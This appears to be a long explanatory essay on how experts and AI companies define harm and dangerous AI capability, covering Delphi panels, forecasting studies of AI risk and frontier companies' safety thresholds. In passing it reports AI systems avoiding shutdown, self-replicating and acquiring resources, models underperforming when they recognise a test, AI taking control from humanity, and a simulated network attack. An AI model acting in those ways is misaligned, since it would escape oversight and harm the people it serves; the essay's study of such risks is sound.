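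The experts' comments suggest that some of them interpreted the study's risk categories differently. One argued that dangerous capabilities had already caused severe harm, because AI-enhanced drones had added thousands of casualties to the war in Ukraine. The researchers put deliberate use of AI as a weapon under a separate risk, "weapons and cyberattacks", though they accept that the two overlap. An expert who counts drones under dangerous capabilities will rate both risks differently from one who counts them under weapons and cyberattacks.

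Another expert asked what "harm" should be measured against. Some versions of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function give results that are too high for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths as harm or to compare the formula with the most plausible alternative. If that alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover, it could leave them no better off. The philosophers and computer scientists disagreed about this same choice of default, and the severity scale doesn't settle it.

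The problem made the panel's ratings of one risk, "AI welfare and rights", unreliable. The scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Some experts rated harm to AI systems, while others rated harm to humans who wrongly believe that AI systems have feelings. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

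The study gives more evidence about how experts sort cases under someone else's wording than about the other three levels of agreement. A regulator could use the ratings to decide which risks to look at first, but would need a different exercise to find out whether the experts accept the definition of "dangerous capability".

### A panel that wrote a definition

The World Health Organization ran a Delphi exercise to define the illness that patients had named long COVID. By 2021, doctors and researchers were using several names and time limits for it, which made their studies hard to compare. A panel of 265 patients, clinicians, researchers and WHO staff assessed 45 items in 14 domains over two rounds. The items covered questions such as which symptoms to include, how long they should last and whether a patient needs proof of infection.

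The WHO published the resulting definition in October 2021. It applies to people with a probable or confirmed infection, usually three months after the infection began. Their symptoms must have lasted at least two months, and no other diagnosis can explain them. Common symptoms include fatigue, shortness of breath and trouble thinking clearly, and they generally affect everyday life.

This is much closer to an agreed definition than a set of ratings is, because the panel judged each part of the definition separately. The time limits also make it fairly easy to apply. But "usually" and "generally" leave room for doctors to disagree about a patient, and they may have helped the panel agree. The definition covered only adults, and its makers expected to change it as they learned more.

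The WHO issued a separate definition of long COVID for children and adolescents in 2023. In 2024 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, proposed a broader definition. It requires the illness to have been present for at least three months, but it does not require proof of the original infection and drops the WHO's requirement that no other diagnosis explain the symptoms. A patient exhausted by diabetes that developed after an infection could therefore meet the American definition but not the WHO's.

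The WHO's panel made a usable definition in a few months, and its successors could see exactly which parts they were changing. That is a good result for a new illness, but the panel's members mostly shared the goal of identifying and studying patients. The developer and the evaluator in the waterworks dispute have no such common goal, and their lawyers would argue at length over a definition that included the word "usually".

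### Pressure to agree

Anonymity stops panel members from deferring to the most famous participant, but they can still defer to the majority. Cyphert and Gant tested this in a 1971 Delphi study of educational goals by telling participants that the group had rated an item high when it had actually rated it low. In the next round, participants rated the item well above average.

This experiment means that a narrower spread in the last round of a Delphi study is weak evidence that anyone found a better argument. It doesn't show that people in ordinary Delphi studies change their minds for bad reasons, since it is sensible to wonder whether you have missed something when forty specialists disagree with you. Organisers can ask people who change their ratings to explain why, and publish the first-round answers next to the final ones.

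Agreement can also rise because dissenters leave. In the invented panel of twenty, three people strongly opposed testing with refusals off. If they tire of being outvoted and quit, support rises from 80 to 94 per cent and every remaining answer is within one point of the median, even though nobody has changed their mind. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, cite reports of studies that lost more than 90 per cent of their participants. A regulator should ask how the people who left had answered before they quit.

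### Who is on the panel

Kahan and colleagues (1996) found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to think it appropriate in more cases than other doctors do. The survey on thresholds shows a similar effect of people's jobs. Its experts' average answer on whether compute thresholds should trigger further scrutiny was 0.68. If half the panel had come from companies and half from elsewhere, with the same average answer from each group, the overall average would have been about 0.31, which looks much more like indecision.

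Only nine of the panel's 272 experts worked for frontier AI companies, about 4 per cent of those who named their type of employer. Four fifths came from Europe or North America. Some had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their peers. They also cite research in which specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, did. The panel's figure of 21.5 per cent is therefore better evidence of what concerned specialists believe than of how likely a catastrophe is.

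Deciding who should be on a panel that defines harm is harder. Speed and Metwally compared panels of six senior fitness experts with less experienced practitioners who would have qualified for an ordinary Delphi study. In their study of strength training, 65 per cent of the less experienced group's ratings agreed in direction with the seniors', but only 38 per cent of their explanations used similar reasoning. Speed and Metwally conclude that including the less experienced group risked distorting the results. That might be right for training plans, but the comparison treats the senior panel's reasoning as the standard, so any difference counts against the other group. People who live near a waterworks would do badly on such a test, even though they may know better than a security specialist how a day without water affects a care home.

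A regulator could run separate panels for specialists, companies and residents, and report how their answers differ before trying to combine them. If all three panels accept a definition, that is stronger evidence of agreement than a high score from one mixed panel, where a large group's scores can hide a small group's objections.

### What difference the wording makes

Small changes to a question can greatly change the answers. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

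AI specialists can give very different answers to questions that sound alike. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why occupations should take 69 years longer.

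This is a serious difficulty for a panel on definitions, because its task is to settle the wording. Suppose 85 per cent of the panel say that a model that "lets amateurs attack a waterworks" has a dangerous capability. Only 60 per cent might say the same of a model that "raises amateurs' success rate from 30 to 40 per cent", although both phrases describe the new model in the invented trial. The regulator could give each wording to a random half of the panel. If the results differ by much, the panel has not yet agreed on anything that a rule could safely use.

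A pre-test helps with plain ambiguity, as the $10 billion threshold showed, but six testers won't find every problem. As with the Habermas Machine's statements, the organisers can have members sort new cases separately as a further check, then send any disputed cases back for another round.

### Letting AI summarise the rounds

Summarizing hundreds of comments fairly takes a lot of work, and whoever does it has considerable influence over what the panel thinks next. Between rounds, Saeri and colleagues showed their experts charts of the ratings and a summary of the comments written by a language model, with the original comments underneath.

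One summary covered twelve comments about AI systems that pursue their own goals. It began with the experts who expected substantial to severe harm, moved on to doubts about whether precautions would work, and only then turned to those who thought AI has no goals of its own. It represented these sceptics fairly, but a hurried reader might have stopped before reaching them. A human facilitator could have chosen the same order, so the best safeguard in either case is to keep the original comments available, as the researchers did.

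*A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system with a human reviewer at revising statements after the first round of a study on RNA-based medicines. For definitions, revising is more delicate than summarising. If a reviser changes "can help an amateur" to "can significantly help an amateur", the panel may agree more in the next round because each member can interpret "significantly" by their own standard.

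Speed and Metwally had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro review the published evidence and answer the questionnaire alongside the human experts. On 19 of 20 questions about insomnia, it took the same side as most of a panel of six specialists. Its explanations drew on research and general principles but never on practical experience or feasibility. In the endurance training study, it chose "neutral" or "unsure" less often than the humans did.

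Their most useful idea for definitions, which doesn't depend on AI, is "conditional consensus", where experts give different ratings but their reasons show that they accept the same conditions. In the study of strength training, 94 of 159 items fell into this category and only 60 reached strong consensus. The developer and the evaluator might give opposite ratings to "evaluators should switch refusals off", but both explain that they would accept it for deciding who files a report and not for deciding who must halt a release. Counting only their ratings would show a deadlock. The weakness is that one facilitator decided which disagreements the conditions had resolved, and the parties might not accept those decisions.

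Some researchers have replaced the whole panel with language models. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* describes a repeat of an earlier study on the future of AI in pathology, with models answering in place of the experts. Every model reached consensus on more of the 180 questions than the humans had, but this is weaker evidence of agreement because five answers from the same model are not five independent opinions. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) notes a related problem, that its artificial panel lacked the strong clashes of argument that push people towards a compromise. The models used in these studies are now old, but newer ones would still lack the stakes that human panellists can have in the outcome, such as a waterworks to protect or a release they might have to delay.

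A human panel has those interests, and a regulator needs to hear about them. The organisers can use a model to draft the summary, then ask the minority whether it states their objection correctly before the next round of rating. If they say no, the organisers have found a mistake that a rising percentage of agreement would have hidden.

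## Adversarial collaboration between experts who disagree

Members of a Delphi panel answer separately and see only what the organisers pass on. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and try to settle in advance what evidence would change each person's mind. The developer and the evaluator could design the next waterworks trial this way. Mathematicians and economists have shown that, under certain assumptions, honest people who keep comparing estimates should end up agreeing. But when experts on AI risk tried something similar for two months, they hardly changed their views.

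### Why honest reasoners should agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and then receive different information, their current estimates of an event's probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if there are finitely many possibilities and the two people take turns announcing their estimates, revising them after each announcement, they reach the same estimate after a finite number of steps.

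Suppose someone draws one of nine tickets, numbered 1 to 9, and Anna and Ben have to estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Anna learns only whether the number is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in the range 1–4, 5–8, or is 9. Both know these rules. The ticket is number 1, so Anna says one third and Ben says one half. After hearing Ben's answer, Anna says one third again. If the ticket had been 4, she would have worked that out from Ben's answer and said she was certain. Ben can now rule out 4, so he says one third too. He learned something from hearing Anna repeat her answer, even though she gave no reasons for it.

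The result depends on Anna and Ben starting with the same beliefs (every ticket is equally likely), reporting honestly, reasoning correctly and talking about the same proposition. In real disputes, even the first assumption can be hard to check. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, says that people debating existential risks rarely say what belief they started from.

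The last assumption fails when people use a word in different senses. Suppose the ticket's number is 4, and Anna and Ben are each asked for the probability that it is "low". Anna takes "low" to mean 3 or less and knows that the number is at least 4, so she says zero. Ben takes it to mean 4 or less and knows that the number is at most 4, so he says 100 per cent. Both answers are honest and correct, but repeating them would not bring Anna and Ben any closer to agreement. Parties therefore need to deal with verbal disputes before they treat each other's estimates as evidence.

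### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not engaged properly with the case for worrying about AI, or that the tournament had recruited the wrong experts.

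The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023 to find out. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024), describes how the study brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. In the tournament, the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent.

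Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Participants also argued in an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became combative. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussion contributed little to that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

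The two sides mostly understood each other. In a survey at the end, each side described its opponents' best arguments in much the same terms as the opponents themselves did. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary spotted one exception. The sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

### Defining a catastrophe

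The organisers gave everyone the same operational definition. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. A collapse meant at least a million years with either annual world output below $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million. AI counted as the cause if more than 80 per cent of a panel of the funder's researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022.

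This test of causation is counterfactual, so it has the same problem with preemption as the counterfactual account of harm. If an AI system wiped out humanity a day before an unrelated virus would have done so, a panel that applied the test strictly would have to say that AI was not the cause. Since no panel could vote after an extinction, the forecasters had to imagine how one would vote.

Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader called Ryan estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expected. In several of Ryan's scenarios, humanity loses control of its future to AI systems, but the definition isn't met because the economy booms and plenty of people stay alive. The Institute replied that it had first wanted a broader definition that included an unrecoverable dystopia, but had struggled to find satisfactory criteria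 for judging whether one had occurred. Its advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse covered enough. The organisers made the question answerable for everyone by excluding cases that some people care about most.

However, the narrow definition does not explain the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32 per cent for the concerned group and 1 per cent for the sceptics. The ratio between the medians fell from nearly 170 to 32, but the difference in percentage points grew.

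### Scoring a crux

A question makes a good crux if people are unsure of the answer and would change their minds once they knew it. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the implied risk of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

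They scored each question by its value of information, the average amount by which the answer would change someone's estimate. If C is the event and U is the catastrophe, then

value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of some event. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate will rise to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 0.41 per cent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is about 1. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0076 if the event happens and 0.00098 if it doesn't, which gives

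value = 0.2 × 0.0076 + 0.8 × 0.00098 ≈ 0.0023

A question whose answer revealed whether the catastrophe would occur would get the maximum score of 0.0243, and this question scores about 9.5 per cent of that. That is typical of the best question for an individual sceptic, while the median for concerned participants was 5.3 per cent.

The score depends heavily on the scale, which is why a question can score so low even when its answer could more than triple someone's estimate. The same question would score 48 per cent of the maximum if we measured the average change in percentage points, but only 1.4 per cent if we squared the changes before averaging them. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18 per cent. This is a reasonable choice, but the figure of "5 per cent of the disagreement" depends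 on it.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The answer to a question can change one side's risk estimates without affecting the other's. The concerned group's best question with a 2030 deadline was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The answer would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. The researchers therefore also calculated how much each answer would, in expectation, reduce the disagreement between a particular sceptic and a particular concerned participant.

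In an invented example of an excellent shared crux, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40 per cent. Both think a catastrophe is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44 per cent. Finding out whether the growth happened would resolve almost all of their disagreement.

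The best real crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find three abilities in the most advanced models by the end of 2030. The models would have to be able to plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows the forecasts of the pair who were in the middle of the ranking on this question, under the aliases that the researchers gave them:

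| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two forecasts into a 22 per cent chance of a positive finding. Weighted by that chance, the gap afterwards averages about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35 per cent of the disagreement.

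Blake and Yael disagree much more about what a positive finding would mean than about how likely it is. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael will become more worried and Blake will hardly react, so the gap will widen. It will narrow only if they find nothing, because Yael will then become slightly less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a positive finding, raising their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but sees only a 1 per cent chance of that finding. Mathematically, someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 per cent.

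The answer would reduce disagreement more for other pairs. It would remove 23 per cent of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, a concerned participant (both aliases). But some concerned participants said a positive finding would make them *less* worried, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous models in time.

The wording could also lead the two sides to argue in 2030 about whether the crux has occurred, much as the waterworks parties argue about whether the new model has a dangerous capability. The evaluators decide by their own standards whether a model is "effective" at acquiring resources. One sceptic noted that a model might have all three abilities "but only barely", and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong thought that one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others.

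### More agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10, in each case because of AI. These were the median forecasts:

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
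|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of something terrible at 40 per cent and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent, though they expected it at very different times. The totals are similar partly because they add up several possible outcomes, and the two groups feared different ones. The sceptics' median for a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100 was 4 per cent, twice the concerned group's. For AI intentionally causing extinction by then, the sceptics' median was 0.02 per cent and the concerned group's was 12 per cent.

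Experts whose forecasts remain far apart may still agree enough about policy for some decisions. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. A regulator deciding whether to require safety tests may not need experts to agree on the forecasts, but one deciding how urgently to act still has to consider whether the danger is likely to come in 2045 or 2450.

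### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a simpler technique called "double crux". Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that could change either person's mind about the first, and investigate that instead. In the waterworks dispute, the second claim might be that amateurs can get past the customer version's refusals within a day. The evaluator could agree to drop its objection if nearly all fresh volunteers fail, and the developer could agree to delay the release if most succeed. This is close to the case of Alice and Bob, because the parties agree on what each result would mean and can get a result within weeks.

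The evidence for double crux seems to come mainly from people who teach and use it rather than from controlled trials. The Forecasting Research Institute's study is a useful though indirect test, because its pairs spent weeks looking for shared cruxes with help from moderators and found only weak ones. However, the two methods use the word "crux" differently. In conversation, people often call something a crux if it would change their mind, however unlikely it is. By that standard, a finding of dangerous capabilities is a strong crux for the median sceptic, whose estimate would rise tenfold, but it scores poorly in the study because the sceptic doesn't expect it to happen.

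Both methods also depend on people knowing what would change their minds, and the study gives reasons to doubt that they do. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but several later lowered their forecasts because of political attention to AI. The researchers also asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants' median forecast of an existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17 per cent when they spent about an hour on a version of it. The lower figure was below their forecast without the disasters. The developer and the evaluator should therefore take time to decide what each trial result would commit them to, and write it down before the trial starts.

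Adversarial collaborators in other fields can often choose a question they can answer within the project. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) examined whether political ideology is related to rigid beliefs. It defined rigidity as updating beliefs less in line with the evidence, and tested three hypotheses in two studies with 6,181 people in total. By contrast, the participants in the AI study had to choose cruxes that most of them could not check for seven years.

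### Finding the disagreement without the experts

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong try to locate disagreements about AI without bringing anyone together. They used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models divided each argument into five types of premises: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the premises where they first differed.

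On existential risk, 40.1 per cent of these root disagreements were about causes, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about current facts and 11.1 per cent about values, which leaves about 4 per cent for definitions. If this is right, defining terms more carefully would settle little of the debate.

The method may undercount disputes about words, though. It looks for incompatible claims about the same proposition, but people who use a word in different senses are making claims about different propositions. Speakers also left 39.7 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover how the disagreements were sorted.

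In the debate about AI and human relationships, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs of conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 82 per cent in the debate about existential risk. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but preferred real human interaction. Koçak and colleagues class this as a disagreement about values. Kuyda and Huberman also disagree about what a measure of loneliness leaves out, and parties trying to define psychological harm from AI would soon face the same disagreement.

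Koçak and colleagues say the Forecasting Research Institute's study supports their finding that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts. The support is weaker than it seems, because the study collected probability estimates, which were unlikely to reveal disagreements about values.

### Explaining the lack of convergence

Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups differ in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group tended to think that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large mammals, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In terms of Aumann's theorem, the groups had different starting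 beliefs, and neither trusted the other's reasoning enough to treat its estimates as strong evidence.

Readers of the Institute's summary questioned parts of this. One said that we can't call the preference for theoretical argument a worldview until we know whether the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another suggested that people who predict a break with history have to offer longer arguments, regardless of which kind of argument they prefer. A third thought that if such an argument fails to persuade careful forecasters after many hours, its supporters should trust it less. A concerned participant replied that those forecasters had built their records on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records at least as good.

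The way participants were chosen probably made the result starker. The organisers chose sceptics who already had low estimates and concerned people whom they expected to have high ones, and people with firm views may be less likely to change them. But the earlier tournament did not choose its superforecasters for their scepticism, and they hardly changed their views either. The choice of questions must also have mattered, since events before 2030 can reveal only a limited amount about 2100, and the researchers never asked how people would respond if several surprising events happened together.

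I don't think we should expect a discussion to remove differences in starting beliefs or in what counts as evidence, especially one that produced few new facts. A record of successful predictions might do more, but so far it favours neither side. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* looks at 38 questions from the earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

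## How AI companies defined dangerous capability

Forecasters who study AI risk can finish a project disagreeing almost as much as when they started, because nobody has to act on a shared estimate. AI companies have less freedom to disagree. Since 2023, many have published policies that define when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and outsiders can compare these definitions. The companies have come closest to a common definition for biological weapons, although they agree mostly on the wording.

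### The biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds contains the common definition. It followed discussions among member companies and specialists from universities, industry and government. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly enable people with "limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus.

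The Forum seems to have reached this consensus more by identifying what its members already agreed on than by negotiating. Six members had already published their own thresholds, and the common definition is roughly what those thresholds shared. The Forum doesn't name the specialists, describe how the discussions ran or record any objections, so readers can't tell how much the dialogue added to the existing agreement.

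The Forum is open about what the definition leaves unsettled. Every company describes the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and has to judge for itself how much help that is. The companies also differ over what to compare the model with and whom it has to help. These were their wordings in May 2025:

| Company | How much help | To whom | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" | A "non-subject matter expert" | Other public research or tools |
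| Anthropic | "Significantly assist" | People with basic science or engineering backgrounds | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "Significantly assist" | A "low-resourced actor" | No baseline in the wording |
| Meta | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other public research or tools |
| Microsoft ("critical" level) | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | A "low-skilled actor" | No baseline in the wording |
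| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

Anthropic and OpenAI define dangerous capability with someone like a recent science graduate in mind. Microsoft classes such a person as medium-skilled, so a model that gives them meaningful help reaches only Microsoft's "high" level. To reach "critical", a model must give similar help to a low-skilled person or help an expert create something new and highly dangerous. Amazon uses the term "non-subject matter expert", which could include a professor of engineering.

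The baseline can make just as much difference. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all accept the same test of harmless laboratory work and agree that doubling the score is significant. Volunteers score 20 points with the tools of 2021, 24 with those of 2023, 40 with today's free tools and 50 with a new model. The score with the new model is 2.5 times OpenAI's 2021 baseline, slightly more than twice Anthropic's 2023 baseline and only 1.25 times Amazon's baseline of today's free tools, so the model crosses the threshold for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Amazon.

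The two fixed dates also fall on either side of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the chatbots of 2023 count as "online resources".

### How far the agreement went

The six companies nearly agree on wording but agree less about particular cases. According to the Forum, they fully agree only that measuring how much a model helps low-skilled people is important, and the example of the science graduate shows that they disagree about who counts as low-skilled.

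AI companies have settled even less about how to measure dangerous capability. The Forum recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together, because a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed the threshold, but says it is still unclear which combination would be enough. Anthropic went further and decided, before seeing the results of its own trials, that a doubling of people's scores would be a warning sign. As Anterola and colleagues report, scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so it is uncertain whether the true factor for Opus 4.5 is below 2. Models that recognise a trial as a test may also perform worse in it.

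The Forum recommends that crossing the threshold should mainly inform decisions about further assessment or safeguards, because a model's advice doesn't supply a laboratory or dangerous materials. Such a mild consequence probably made the threshold easier to accept.

Companies have also applied the safeguards tied to a threshold without deciding whether a model had reached it. In 2025 OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biology, but treated the model as if it did. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Treating a doubtful case as dangerous is sensible when a mistake could be disastrous, but it also lets a company avoid defining "significant".

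Later versions of the policies did not clearly bring the companies' definitions closer together. In September 2025 Google DeepMind replaced "significantly assist" with uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The new wording adds a baseline, but "severe scale" is no more precise than "significantly". By April 2026 Anthropic's policy no longer specified in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The standard was instead "a compelling argument" that the model did not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm.

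Anthropic also had trouble with its higher threshold, which covers significant help to expert teams. It acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if the wording was taken "at face value". But it said this very literal reading missed the risks the policy was about, and that it would probably revise the text.

### Twelve policies compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version) compares the policies of twelve companies, several of which published them after making commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. All twelve companies describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven promise to protect their models' weights from theft. Nine define capability thresholds, and a slightly different group of nine say when they would halt a release. Eight say when they would stop developing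 a model, and seven say they will test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do.

Companies seem more willing to promise a review process than a halt, though the pattern is loose, since protecting weights is also expensive. METR counted whether a policy contains each element, which is only weak evidence that two companies mean the same thing by it. The five policies without a commitment to full testing matter for cases like the waterworks trial, because a company without that commitment can more easily test a model with refusals on and report that it is harmless.

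The policies don't cover the same harms either. Meta's covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has a policy that covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, with no capability thresholds. Both companies might say their policies deal with serious risks, but they would list very different incidents.

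The companies also disagree about whether to set precise thresholds. xAI and Magic, a small company that builds coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft prefers to describe its levels in words, and argues that this gives it flexibility while people are still learning how to assess the risks. This is a reasonable defence of vague definitions, because a company that commits to a number too early may find that it measures the wrong thing.

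### Less agreement about cyber attacks

The companies agree less about cyber attacks, even though evaluators can measure a model's ability to carry them out much better than its ability to help with biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues compare how Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic word their definitions.

A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold depends instead on what the model can do, for example whether it can automate an entire attack against "reasonably hardened targets". A model that automates a kind of attack that few criminals have any use for could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

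Anthropic has no threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. In an earlier version of its policy, it wrote that these abilities could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". In February 2026 it dropped the category without settling either, though it continued to test for these abilities.

Two releases in April 2026 showed why it matters whether a company's policy sets a threshold. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed every step in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. OpenAI classed its model as "High", added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's policy required no response to the stronger result because the policy had no threshold for that result to cross. A company can still take precautions that its policy does not require, but outsiders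 can't hold it to them in the same way.

### Translating thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose translating both kinds of threshold into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They do this once for a world with the model and once for a world without it, and subtract:

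additional harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Figures are marked 1 with the model and 0 without it. The total is the sum of the results for every type of attack.

Suppose criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small waterworks. One attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success does $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. With the new model they make 2,000 attempts, and three in 100 succeed. The damage from each success stays the same, so the expected harm is $60 million and the model adds $50 million.

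The total also depends on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the total by 1 for public access and by less for restricted access. The factor can exceed 1 if anyone can download the weights, because people can then remove the safeguards. If selling only to vetted customers cuts exposure to a tenth, the model in the example adds $5 million instead of $50 million. A regulator with a limit of $20 million would refuse a public release but allow a restricted one.

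This puts a capability and an outcome on one scale, which is better than comparing adjectives. But it doesn't specify the baseline, so the developer and the evaluator could still disagree about what to subtract.

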